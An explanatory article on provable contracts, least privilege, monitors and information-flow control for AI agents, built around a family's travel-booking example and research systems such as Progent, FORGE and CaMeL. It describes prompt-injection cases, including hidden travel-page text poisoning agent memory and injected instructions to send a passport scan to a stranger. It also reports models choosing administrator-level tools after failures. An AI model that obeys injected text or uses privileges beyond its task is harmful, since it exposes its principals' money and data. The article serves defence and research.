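# Provable contracts between AI agents and least-privilege guarantees for AI systems

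## What are provable contracts and least-privilege guarantees?

A provable contract is an agreement written in a language precise enough for a machine to check. An action runs only if a program has first checked a proof, or other verifiable evidence, that the action complies with the agreement. A least-privilege guarantee is an assurance that a program holds only the permissions its task needs, regardless of what it tries to do with them. Computer scientists developed most of the underlying ideas for ordinary software between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. In the 2020s, researchers began adapting them to AI agents, which are AI models together with the software that lets them act, such as by sending an email, paying a bill, or hiring another agent.

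*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is built around a small commercial case. A family wants a three-night trip that requires a visa. The family's agent hires a second agent, which a travel agency built and runs for its own business. The agency's agent will spend up to 2,000 euros of the family's money and send a passport to a consulate. If a hotel pays the agency a commission, the agent might book that hotel over a better one, and the family would have a hard time finding out because they cannot look inside the agent.

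An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, so the family is one agent's principal and the agency is the other's. A *tool call* is an agent's request to run an operation, such as making a payment, reading a file or sending an email. A language model on its own only produces text, so other software carries out the request and can check it first.

### Instructions, training and compensation

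The family can write "spend at most 2,000 euros" into the agent's instructions, which makes overspending less likely. But the instruction is only text for the model to process. If the agent adds up its bookings wrongly or forgets a fee, the instruction can't block a payment that exceeds the limit.

Text from strangers reaches the model by the same route. *Prompt injection* is text in the material an agent reads that redirects the agent from its principal's instructions. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration, built by the security company Forcepoint, that is close to the family's case. A web page looked to people like an ordinary travel-booking advisory but held hidden text for AI systems. A travel assistant stored that text in its long-term memory as fact, and when a user later asked for travel advice, it recommended the attacker's fake provider.

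That was a vendor's proof of concept, but cruder attempts are already on the open web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step directions for any agent able to make payments. Google, using an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month, measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so it does not show how common such pages are. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

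Developers train models to resist hidden instructions, and The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that this now works well. The same article describes an attack that contains no instructions. A planted product review reuses the identifier of a real button, and an agent that means to click "Read More" clicks "Buy Now". The agent is still doing its principal's task, but with false information. More training is not a reliable remedy either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of test attacks may just repeat the same attack.

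Prompt injection may have no complete fix at the level of the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that training and detection both try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command, can be properly fixed because programmers can send the database commands and data separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in that way. The Record quotes the agency's advice to manage the attack as a residual risk through careful design and operation, since no product removes it.

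A person could approve every tool call, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Approval also depends on the person seeing the relevant details. The Hacker News notes that in the "Buy Now" attack, the approval prompt showed only that the agent was about to click an element, not which one.

The remaining protection is the law, which has long let people deal with strangers whose intentions they could not know, because a party that breaks a contract may have to pay compensation. The travel agency may be liable for what its agent does, which gives it a reason to build a careful one. The agent is not generally a legal person, and Ciliberto and colleagues add that even if it were, a legal duty alone would not give it a reason to care about a breach. Compensation also comes only after the harm. A court can make the agency refund an overpriced hotel,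 but it cannot retrieve a passport scan that has been emailed to a stranger.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

An older approach in computer security is to assume that a program may misbehave and limit the harm it can do. A *privilege* is a permission to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading one folder or charging one card. An agent's *authority* is everything it can bring about with its privileges. Forcepoint's researchers, as reported by Help Net Security, observe that an injection has more impact when the agent has more privilege. They consider an agent that can only summarise pages a low risk, and one that can send emails or make payments a valuable target. The NCSC describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". For example, an attacker with no access to the family's card can get the agent, which has access, to make the payment.

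Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this line of thought into a list of design principles in 1975. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still put the original page before students of a computer-security course. Under *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens an investigation, because when somebody misuses a privilege, only the programs that hold it need an audit. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for whatever entity in the computer holds the authorisations. The literature on AI agents uses the word for the person behind the agent.)

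Two other principles on the same page apply to agents. *Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a system that grants permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a system of prohibitions allows access that should be denied and may go unnoticed for a long time. *Complete mediation* requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege depends on this, because removing an agent's permission to read the family's email achieves nothing if the agent can reach the mailbox through an unchecked route.

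Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had already described the component that does the checking. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that some legitimate user would be hostile and able to run programs of their own. Their answer was the *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

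- nobody can tamper with it;
- it always runs, with no way around it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The Honeywell HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, shows why all of them matter. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

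Anderson was also sceptical of testing by attack. Teams of hired intruders had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but he argued that even if one had resisted them, its security would have remained unknown. Similarly, an AI model that resists a thousand injections in a test may still give way to the next one, whereas an agent without the privilege to open the mailbox cannot open it under any injection, provided the monitor works. This protection depends on conditions that Anderson's concept takes for granted: the system identifies its users correctly, the building and communication lines are secure, and the hardware does not fail.

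An AI agent's *monitor* is a program outside the agent that checks each tool call against a *policy*, a set of rules fixed in advance, and blocks any call the policy does not allow.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Anderson's list of authorised uses is a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations in the cells. Such a table can record that the travel agent may charge the card, but not that it may charge at most 2,000 euros in total, fees included. A policy can be written to keep a running total, but Ciliberto and colleagues argue that showing any policy keeps people safe requires its author to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. They give the example of a self-driving car, where it is easy to state that the car must not crash but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering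 would lead to a crash. They propose instead to write down only what must hold, and to require an argument for each action as it comes up.

A machine can judge the argument only if both the requirement and the argument are formal. A formal statement is a claim in a language with fixed grammar and meaning. A *proof* is a series of steps that leads to the statement by fixed logical rules, and a *proof checker* is a small program that tests whether each step follows. A tool call's *obligation* is the exact statement that must be proved before the call may run.

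Take some invented numbers. The travel agent has committed 1,650 euros and proposes a room at 300 euros, and the booking service may add a fee of up to 5%. If *c* stands for the final charge, the obligation is:

for every possible charge *c*, 1,650 + *c* ≤ 2,000.

The proof is that the charge cannot exceed 300 + 15 = 315 euros, so the total cannot exceed 1,965, which is less than 2,000. If the room instead costs 340 euros, the price alone brings the total to 1,990, still under 2,000, but the largest fee raises the charge to 357 and the total to 2,007. The obligation is then false, so no valid proof of it exists, however capable or persuasive the agent is.

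That proof took no effort to find, but finding a proof is often the hard part. Suppose the agent has to prove that some three-night itinerary fits the budget, with 40 hotels available each night and discounts that depend on the combination. There are 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 itineraries, and the agent may have to search through many of them. Once it finds one that fits, the proof consists of that itinerary and its prices, and the checker only has to add three numbers and apply the discount.

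Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the same point about proofs in general. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding one is a search through an enormous space. Checking is mechanical. MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. (Some proofs are very long, so cheap does not always mean instant.)

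This asymmetry lets parties that do not trust each other divide the work. The untrusted agent searches for a proof, and a small program that everybody can inspect checks it. The result of the check does not depend on who found the proof or why. A checker of a few hundred lines also comes much closer than an operating system to meeting Anderson's requirement for a mechanism small enough to analyse. However, a safe action stays blocked if the agent cannot find a proof for it.

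### What makes a contract provable

Tegmark and Omohundro introduced the term "provable contract" for controls on the physical actions of devices such as drones, robots and the chips that run AI models. In their definition, secure hardware checks compliance with a formal specification "before actions are taken". The evidence can be a mathematical proof or a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved something. Their paper is a manifesto and reports no working contract. Ciliberto and colleagues apply a closely related idea to the tool calls of software agents. They draw on proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety.

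Either party can break a legal contract, but the threat of a court discourages them from doing so. Under a provable contract, Tegmark and Omohundro write, a violation is "provably physically impossible". A proof alone can't guarantee that, because it applies to a mathematical description of the devices and services involved. If the booking service can in fact add a 20% fee, the proof about the 300-euro room is still valid, but the family may end up over budget, at 2,010 euros. Provable contracts are also less flexible than legal ones. A judge can ask what the parties meant by "a suitable hotel", whereas a formal contract needs a definition, or an agreed procedure for deciding, before anyone signs.

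Tegmark and Omohundro present provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The blockchain's cryptography ensures that the agreed code runs correctly and that transactions on the ledger follow from it. A smart contract can therefore release a digital coin when its conditions are met, but it cannot control an email with a passport attached. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same distinction. Their contracts govern real-world payments, bookings and documents, and a blockchain is at most one of the ways to pay.

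### What each guarantee limits

Least privilege limits what an agent can do. The travel agent needs the booking tool, a way to charge the card and a channel to the consulate. It does not need the family's photographs or other bank accounts, and if it has no route to them, no mistake, injection or commission can make it access them. But the agent can still misuse the privileges it needs. For example, it could make three bookings at 900 euros each, for a total of 2,700 euros, and each would be an ordinary use of the booking tool.

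A contract limits what the agent may do with the privileges it keeps. If a clause caps total spending at 2,000, two of those bookings go through, but the third does not because it would bring the total to 2,700, and 2,700 ≤ 2,000 has no proof. A contract protects only what its clauses cover, so one that covers only spending would let the agent copy the family's photographs to a stranger if it still had the privilege to do so.

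Both guarantees hold regardless of the agent's aims or skill, so they provide no assurance about either. An agent that books nothing for 30 days stays within its privileges and spending limit. An agent that does book can still pick the hotel that pays the agency a commission, if the price fits the budget and no clause rules the hotel out.

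## How can an AI agent's permissions be cut to what its task needs?

A set of permissions is *sufficient* for a task if the agent can finish the task using only the tool calls that the set allows. It is *minimal* if it is sufficient but would stop being so if any permission were removed or narrowed. Suppose the family's agent has to pay a translator 180 euros for the visa papers, and is allowed to read the invoice, make payments and send emails. This set is not minimal, because the agent doesn't need email for the task. Permission to pay anybody is also too broad, because permission to pay the translator is enough.

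This definition assumes that somebody knows in advance what the task involves, but with agents, often nobody does. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email with the subject "TODOs for the week" asks for. At the start, the agent only needs to find that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent now has to read other emails, look up the account name ("alice") and post to Slack. Permissions fixed at the start would either have blocked this task or allowed far more than it needed.

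A task can also have several minimal sets. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) simulate a university office where an agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. Any one of the agent's six tools can do this alone, so there are six minimal sets of one tool each. One tool submits the request through an adviser, which is the normal route. Another is an administrator's command that bypasses the usual constraints. By the definition above, the command is as minimal as the adviser's form, but granting it would not be least privilege. Somebody therefore has to rank the tools by how much each can do, and the ranking is not always obvious. For example, it is unclear whether a tool that reads every student's record is more powerful than one that changes a single record.

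### What a permission can specify

A permission can be limited in at least six ways. For the translator's invoice, they might be:

- **tool:** the payment tool, but not email;
- **arguments:** the translator's account as the payee;
- **resource:** the household account, but not the savings account;
- **amount:** at most 180 euros;
- **duration:** until Friday;
- **number of uses:** one.

Leaving out one limit can make the others nearly useless. If a permission caps each payment at 180 euros but doesn't cap the number of payments, an agent can empty an account of 12,000 euros in 67 payments.

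These limits also require a tool with inputs that a rule can refer to, such as the payee field in a payment tool. A browser agent may only have clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that it makes no sense to write policies at that level. They point to ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents, includes a sample policy that forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive one and has not rewritten since. The policy can express this directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but can only approximate it if the agent uses a general command line, where every action is a string of text.

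### Who sets the permissions, and when

People can write the permissions by hand, which suits requirements that stay the same from task to task, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. A language model can infer the permissions from the user's request. Or the agent can start with very few and receive more as the task requires.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an agent should lose any extra right as soon as it has finished the action that needed it. In their proposed design, a long-lived personal agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent gets only the data its task needs, deals with the outside world, and then ceases to exist. If a hidden instruction on a flight-search page takes over the temporary agent, the instruction does not carry over to the next task.

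Official guidance has also moved towards permissions that change during a task. Least privilege is the first of ten non-binding principles that came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, where researchers, AI companies and government bodies discussed how to manage the risks of agents. Under this principle, an agent should have the minimum capabilities for its current task and context, the limits should change as the task does, and wider access should require explicit authorisation. Developers should tie permissions to the task rather than to the agent's lasting identity. The organisation deploying the agent should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers should supply isolated environments to run it in.

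### Progent: rules on a single tool call

Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, combines all three ways of setting permissions. Its policies are lists of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the arguments. For the Slack task, one rule is:

allow *send_slack_msg* when *to* = alice.

The monitor applies the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. In the example, one of the user's emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and calls the email tool, but no rule allows that call, so the monitor blocks it and returns an error explaining why. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

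A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything a stranger could have written. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and by then injected text may be influencing it. Progent therefore checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

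*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. The solver tests this by looking for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If it finds one, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy also removes ten other permissions. Restricting Slack messages to "alice" passes automatically. Adding the email tool does not.

Shi and colleagues prove from this that the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, a property they call *monotonic confinement*. The proof is short because the check enforces that condition at every update, and it holds even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes. But the theorem only covers changes from one policy to the next, so it doesn't guarantee that the first policy was tight enough or that whoever approves the expansions does so carefully.

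Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The theorem gave no protection under this setting, so any improvement came from the policies that the language model wrote. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of that reduction came from the first policy, which lowered the share to 2.5% without any later updates. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results are encouraging evidence about the model's policies, but they cover only two sets of test attacks and don't guarantee security.

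*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on policies that people can easily get wrong, and that injected text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this loosening only if somebody refuses the bad expansions. Progent also doesn't restrict what the agent writes to its user or stop attacks that stay within the task's legitimate permissions, such as a product page that tricks the agent into favouring one seller.

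### FORGE: rules on past actions

Each Progent rule checks only the arguments of the current call. A rule can cap a payment at 180 euros, but it cannot by itself require that a family member approve the invoice first. To enforce that requirement, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier events.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built such a monitor, called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and their results, along with which of these may have influenced which. Policies are written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from recorded ones. One sample rule is:

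Deny(*a*) :- ProtectedAPICall(*a*), not HasApproval(*a*).

The monitor blocks a call to a protected service if it can find no approval for the call. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. Datalog suits these rules because evaluating them on a finite record always terminates and gives a single answer. In customer-service tests, the typical check took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of drug-safety research agents. When only the agents' instructions restricted which of them could use data from the US Food and Drug Administration, they made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and accuracy was unaffected in all 15. On AgentDojo, rules that also trace the influence of untrusted data reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The 14.1% baseline is lower than Progent's partly because the comparison agent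 already had a defensive prompt that repeated the user's request, so the two sets of results do not show which system is better.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, assuming complete mediation and accurate records. The guarantee covers only the Datalog policy. FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy from English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation carries no guarantee, since the model may drop or add a clause. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement.

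### Passing on part of a permission

An agent that hires another agent has to hand over some of its authority. Sharing the family's bank login would give the second agent all the access that login allows. It is safer to give it a *token*, a message listing what its holder may do, with a code that the bank can verify.

In one established design, called a macaroon, anyone who holds a token can add limits to it, but nobody can remove them. The bank keeps a secret key *K* and gives each token a number *n*. It computes a code

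*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *n*),

where *H* is a keyed hash function. Anyone who has the key and the message can compute the code, but working back from the code to the key is infeasible in practice. To add a limit *c*₁, such as "at most 180 euros", the holder computes

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The new holder can add a further limit in the same way. When somebody presents the token, the bank uses *K* to recompute the whole chain. It pays only if the final code matches and the payment meets every limit. Removing *c*₁ would require *s*₀, which the second holder never received. The first agent can therefore narrow the token without contacting the bank, and the second agent cannot widen it again.

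In the example of the translator's invoice, the household account holds 12,000 euros and has no overdraft. The family gives its agent a token for one payment to the translator by Friday. The limit is 200 euros, which leaves room for a late fee. The agent hires a bookkeeping agent and passes on a token with added limits, which allows a payment of at most 180 euros and only today.

| What an agent holds | Who can receive the money | Largest possible loss |
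|---|---|---|
| Full access to the account | Anyone | 12,000 euros |
| Single-use token | The translator | 200 euros |
| Narrower token, held by the second agent | The translator | 180 euros |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the family owes the translator nothing. If the family does owe 180 euros, it can lose at most 20 euros in overpayment through the single-use token and nothing through the narrower one. No token can establish whether an invoice is genuine. The translator's account number must also come from a source the family trusts, because an agent that copies it from a forged invoice will get a valid token for paying the forger.

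The first agent still has its own token after passing on the narrower one. If the bank counts uses by the original number *n*, the two agents can make only one payment between them, and the family's total loss stays at 200 euros or less. If it counts each copy separately, they can make two payments totalling 380 euros, and further copies would raise the total. The hash function prevents anybody from widening a token, but a single-use limit works only if the bank records what has been spent.

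### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

None of this would matter much if agents chose the weakest suitable tool on their own. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do by building 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. As in the enrolment example, each scenario had three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that all six could, because choosing a powerful tool is reasonable if the weaker ones don't work.

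The first call to an ordinary tool always failed with a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but a second call would have succeeded. An agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one available.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In the enrolment task, a small model tried the adviser's form and got an error with an instruction to retry. It used the administrator's command instead, and reported that it had enrolled the student.

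The results show that, even without an attacker, an agent with access to a powerful tool may use it without good reason, most often when another tool fails. The rates are not estimates of how often agents overreach in real use, because the researchers simulated all the tools and made every ordinary tool fail once.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** They instructed agents to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened after failures.
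- **General safety training.** For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests apparently does not teach a model to choose carefully between tools it is allowed to use.
- **Training on privilege itself.** The models first studied examples of good choices and then practised, with rewards for finishing a task with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, with little loss of general ability.

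The last result is a real improvement, but even the best of these models overreached in almost one scenario in five. A much lower rate would still not be a guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something only makes that behavior unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the inputs. If a model correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, an attacker can search for inputs in the other 1%. The trained agent also still has access to the administrator's command, so the only protection is that it chooses not to use it.

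### Showing the agent fewer tools

A system can instead withhold a powerful tool until the agent needs it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes a program that decides at every step which tools the agent can see and call. The program labels each tool as low, medium or high risk. It shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool lies on the best route to the goal and a trusted step has already authorised it. For example, an agent replying to a colleague's email cannot see the sending tool until the system has confirmed the recipient, and an agent that only has to summarise the email never sees that tool.

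On the researchers' own benchmark, which has a registry of 100 tools, an agent given every tool could see 26 risky ones at each step. Their method reduced the average to 0.18. The test agent obeyed every injected instruction it had the tool for. Every injection succeeded when all tools were visible, and 25% succeeded with a simpler filter that showed only the tools needed next and ignored risk. None succeeded with the full method. Seven commercial and open language models gave the same results, 25% with the simpler filter and zero with the full method.

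The zero follows from the design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the software does not offer it. The experiment is more useful as a check that agents can still complete their tasks, and with the recommended settings they completed all of them. But the benchmark is synthetic, and the guarantee depends on where the authorisation comes from. Iyer and Suresh Babu found that the defence fails if injected text can forge the record that a recipient has been confirmed. The protection also ends once the software offers the tool, because an injection can then still change the recipient or the text. The method therefore works best alongside rules on arguments, such as Progent's.

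### Is writing the policy an unsolved problem?

All these methods need someone or something to decide what the task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this an open research problem. An Android app does one job, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed code to inspect, and its task may be described in a single sentence.

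For example, a user might ask an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a website where programmers track their work.) The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. Nobody could have written this policy before hearing the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent has already read comments by strangers, which could influence any new policy it helps to write. The system could erase the agent's memory and start again, which is secure but throws away useful work.

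The best defense of Progent is that it limits the damage from a wrong policy, even though it cannot guarantee a correct one, because the first policy is set before the agent reads any untrusted text and every later expansion needs approval. People can also write a fixed policy by hand, and no inferred policy can override what it forbids. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that let a program work out how a new policy changes an agent's privileges. Progent's solver does this for rules about single tool calls.

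Zhang and colleagues suggest automating the work further with a system that would adjust its data-sharing policies after each task, using a score that balances privacy against success. A separate firewall with fixed rules would guard against mistakes in the learned policies. Users would not have to write long lists of rules, but a policy learned from a score has the same weakness as a trained preference, so only the fixed rules can support a guarantee.

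The objection therefore still stands in part. If a policy is too narrow, the agent is soon refused something it needs, but if the first policy is too wide, every later check can pass. No solver can detect that error, because the user's request is in ordinary language and there is no formal statement of the task to compare the policy with.

### Failed tasks and approval requests

Tight permissions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, agents with the defensive prompt alone completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking them. Adding FORGE's rules reduced successful attacks but also lowered task completion to 62.5%, a loss of roughly one task in five. With a stricter information-flow policy, agents completed only 33.2%. Under attack, FORGE lowered completion by less, from 72.5% to 63.8%.

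Rules can also increase the share of tasks an agent completes. In simulated customer service, FORGE raised it from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. Those rules encoded the company's own conditions for refunds and cancellations, so a blocked call was usually a mistake, and the error message gave the agent a chance to correct it. The AgentDojo rules block actions that resemble attacks, including some that are harmless.

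Bad settings can also make tasks fail. Iyer and Suresh Babu's method gives each possible route to the goal a penalty for risky tools. When they set the penalty too low, the program kept choosing a short route through an unauthorised tool and then withheld that tool, so half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed. With a higher penalty, it chose the longer route that obtained authorisation first, and none of them failed for this reason.

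Approval requests take up the user's time. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, so a long task with many updates could still interrupt its user several times. A user can set the system to refuse all expansions, which would have stopped the Slack task at its second step, or to accept them all, which gives up the theorem's protection. Progent can also accept expansions automatically for chosen tools, such as those that only read trusted local files, and leave the rest to a person. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or switch off security measures that are too burdensome.

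## How can an agent be kept from misusing permissions it does need?

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, usually because that person supplied misleading input. Hardy named the problem in 1988. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location can get the location by exploiting the settings app.

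An AI agent can be a confused deputy even when it has only the permissions it needs. Suppose a family asks its agent to send the consulate any document it requests by email. The agent needs permission to read mail and send files for this task. A stranger then emails that the consulate has a new address for passport scans. The agent acts on the message and sends the scan to the stranger, who never had access to the family's files.

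If the family knows the consulate's address in advance, a rule on the recipient, such as Progent's, blocks this. But if the agent has to look the address up, the real and false addresses differ only in where they came from, which a rule on the address alone cannot check. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agents, including Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and most involved a failure to control how information flowed.

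### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data, updates them as a program combines the data, and checks them before an action runs. Denning described the idea for ordinary software in 1976, and FORGE's rules about untrusted influence are a version of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label for agents. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read the data.

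When a program derives new data from two sources, the result gets the stricter label. Writing ⊔ for "combined with", the integrity rule is

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U.

For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read a result that combines them. For example, if the family, the agency and the consulate may read the passport scan, but only the family and the consulate may read the bank statement, then only the family and the consulate may read a letter that draws on both.

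The monitor checks the labels at each tool call, using two basic rules:

- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences, such as a payment, runs only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor its arguments. A policy can relax this for some arguments, so that an email needs a trusted recipient but may have an untrusted body.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data runs only if every recipient may read the data. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of permitted readers, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

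Under the second rule, an injection can still trigger an email, but the passport scan can go only to people already allowed to read it, which limits the damage.

Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary software, where a programmer can often see which inputs affect which outputs. Any part of a model's input may affect any part of its output, so the safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After the model reads one untrusted email, everything the agent proposes is labeled untrusted, and the first rule blocks every payment.

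### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

The strongest guarantee that labels could support is *noninterference*, which means that secret data have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Let *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ mean that two states of the agent's data agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. If *P*(*d*) is the state after the agent has run on *d*, noninterference requires that

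for all *d*₁ and *d*₂, if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ then *P*(*d*₁) =ₗ *P*(*d*₂).

The same formula works for trust, with "trusted" in place of "public" and "untrusted" in place of "secret". It then requires that nothing a stranger writes can change a trusted result.

Noninterference is very strict. Suppose the family's agent reads a private medical letter and buys travel insurance with medical cover only if the letter mentions an illness. The agent violates noninterference even though it copies nothing from the letter, because the insurer can infer something about the letter from the purchase. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any call with public effects after the agent has read anything secret.

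They therefore settle for a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. It considers one fixed sequence of actions at a time. If *g* is the effect of that sequence on the data, the requirement is that

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

The insurance purchase passes this test because the order is the same whatever the letter contains. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying the letter into the order, but it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of action. Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels and checking them at each call can enforce explicit secrecy. They treat the language model as a deterministic function and leave out covert channels, such as the timing of the calls.

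### CaMeL: planning before reading

The safe labelling rule makes an agent nearly useless once it has read an untrusted email. One way to avoid this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) built on it with CaMeL.

Suppose the family says, "Send Maria at the travel agency the document she asked for in her last email." A system of this kind would work as follows:

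1. A planning model sees only the family's request. It writes a short program that fetches Maria's last email, extracts the name of the document, opens the document, and sends it to Maria's address in the family's contacts.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It stores the text under a variable name and labels it untrusted. The planning model never sees the text.
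3. The interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns a file name, "passport.pdf", and the interpreter records that the name came from the email.
4. The interpreter opens the file. Since the email determined which file it opened, the result carries the labels of both.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the address came from the family's contacts and that Maria may read the passport scan. Both are true, so it sends the email.

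Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to send the family's bank statement to a stranger. The second model may try to follow them, but it can only return a different file name, and no line of the program sends anything to a stranger. If it returns "bank-statement.pdf", the interpreter finds that Maria isn't allowed to read that file and blocks the outgoing email. If the family had asked the agent to use an address given in the email, that address would be untrusted, and the policy could refuse the call or require approval.

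This protection limits which tasks the agent can complete. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore cannot handle the earlier example, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever a "TODOs for the week" email says, because the program would have to exist before anyone knew the tasks. Costa and colleagues call such tasks *data dependent*. A task is *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contain.

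Many useful tasks are data dependent, meaning that what the agent should do depends on what it reads along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does, as in a prompt injection, but here the user would be pleased. They suggest that the difference lies in who wrote the text and how much it changes the task.

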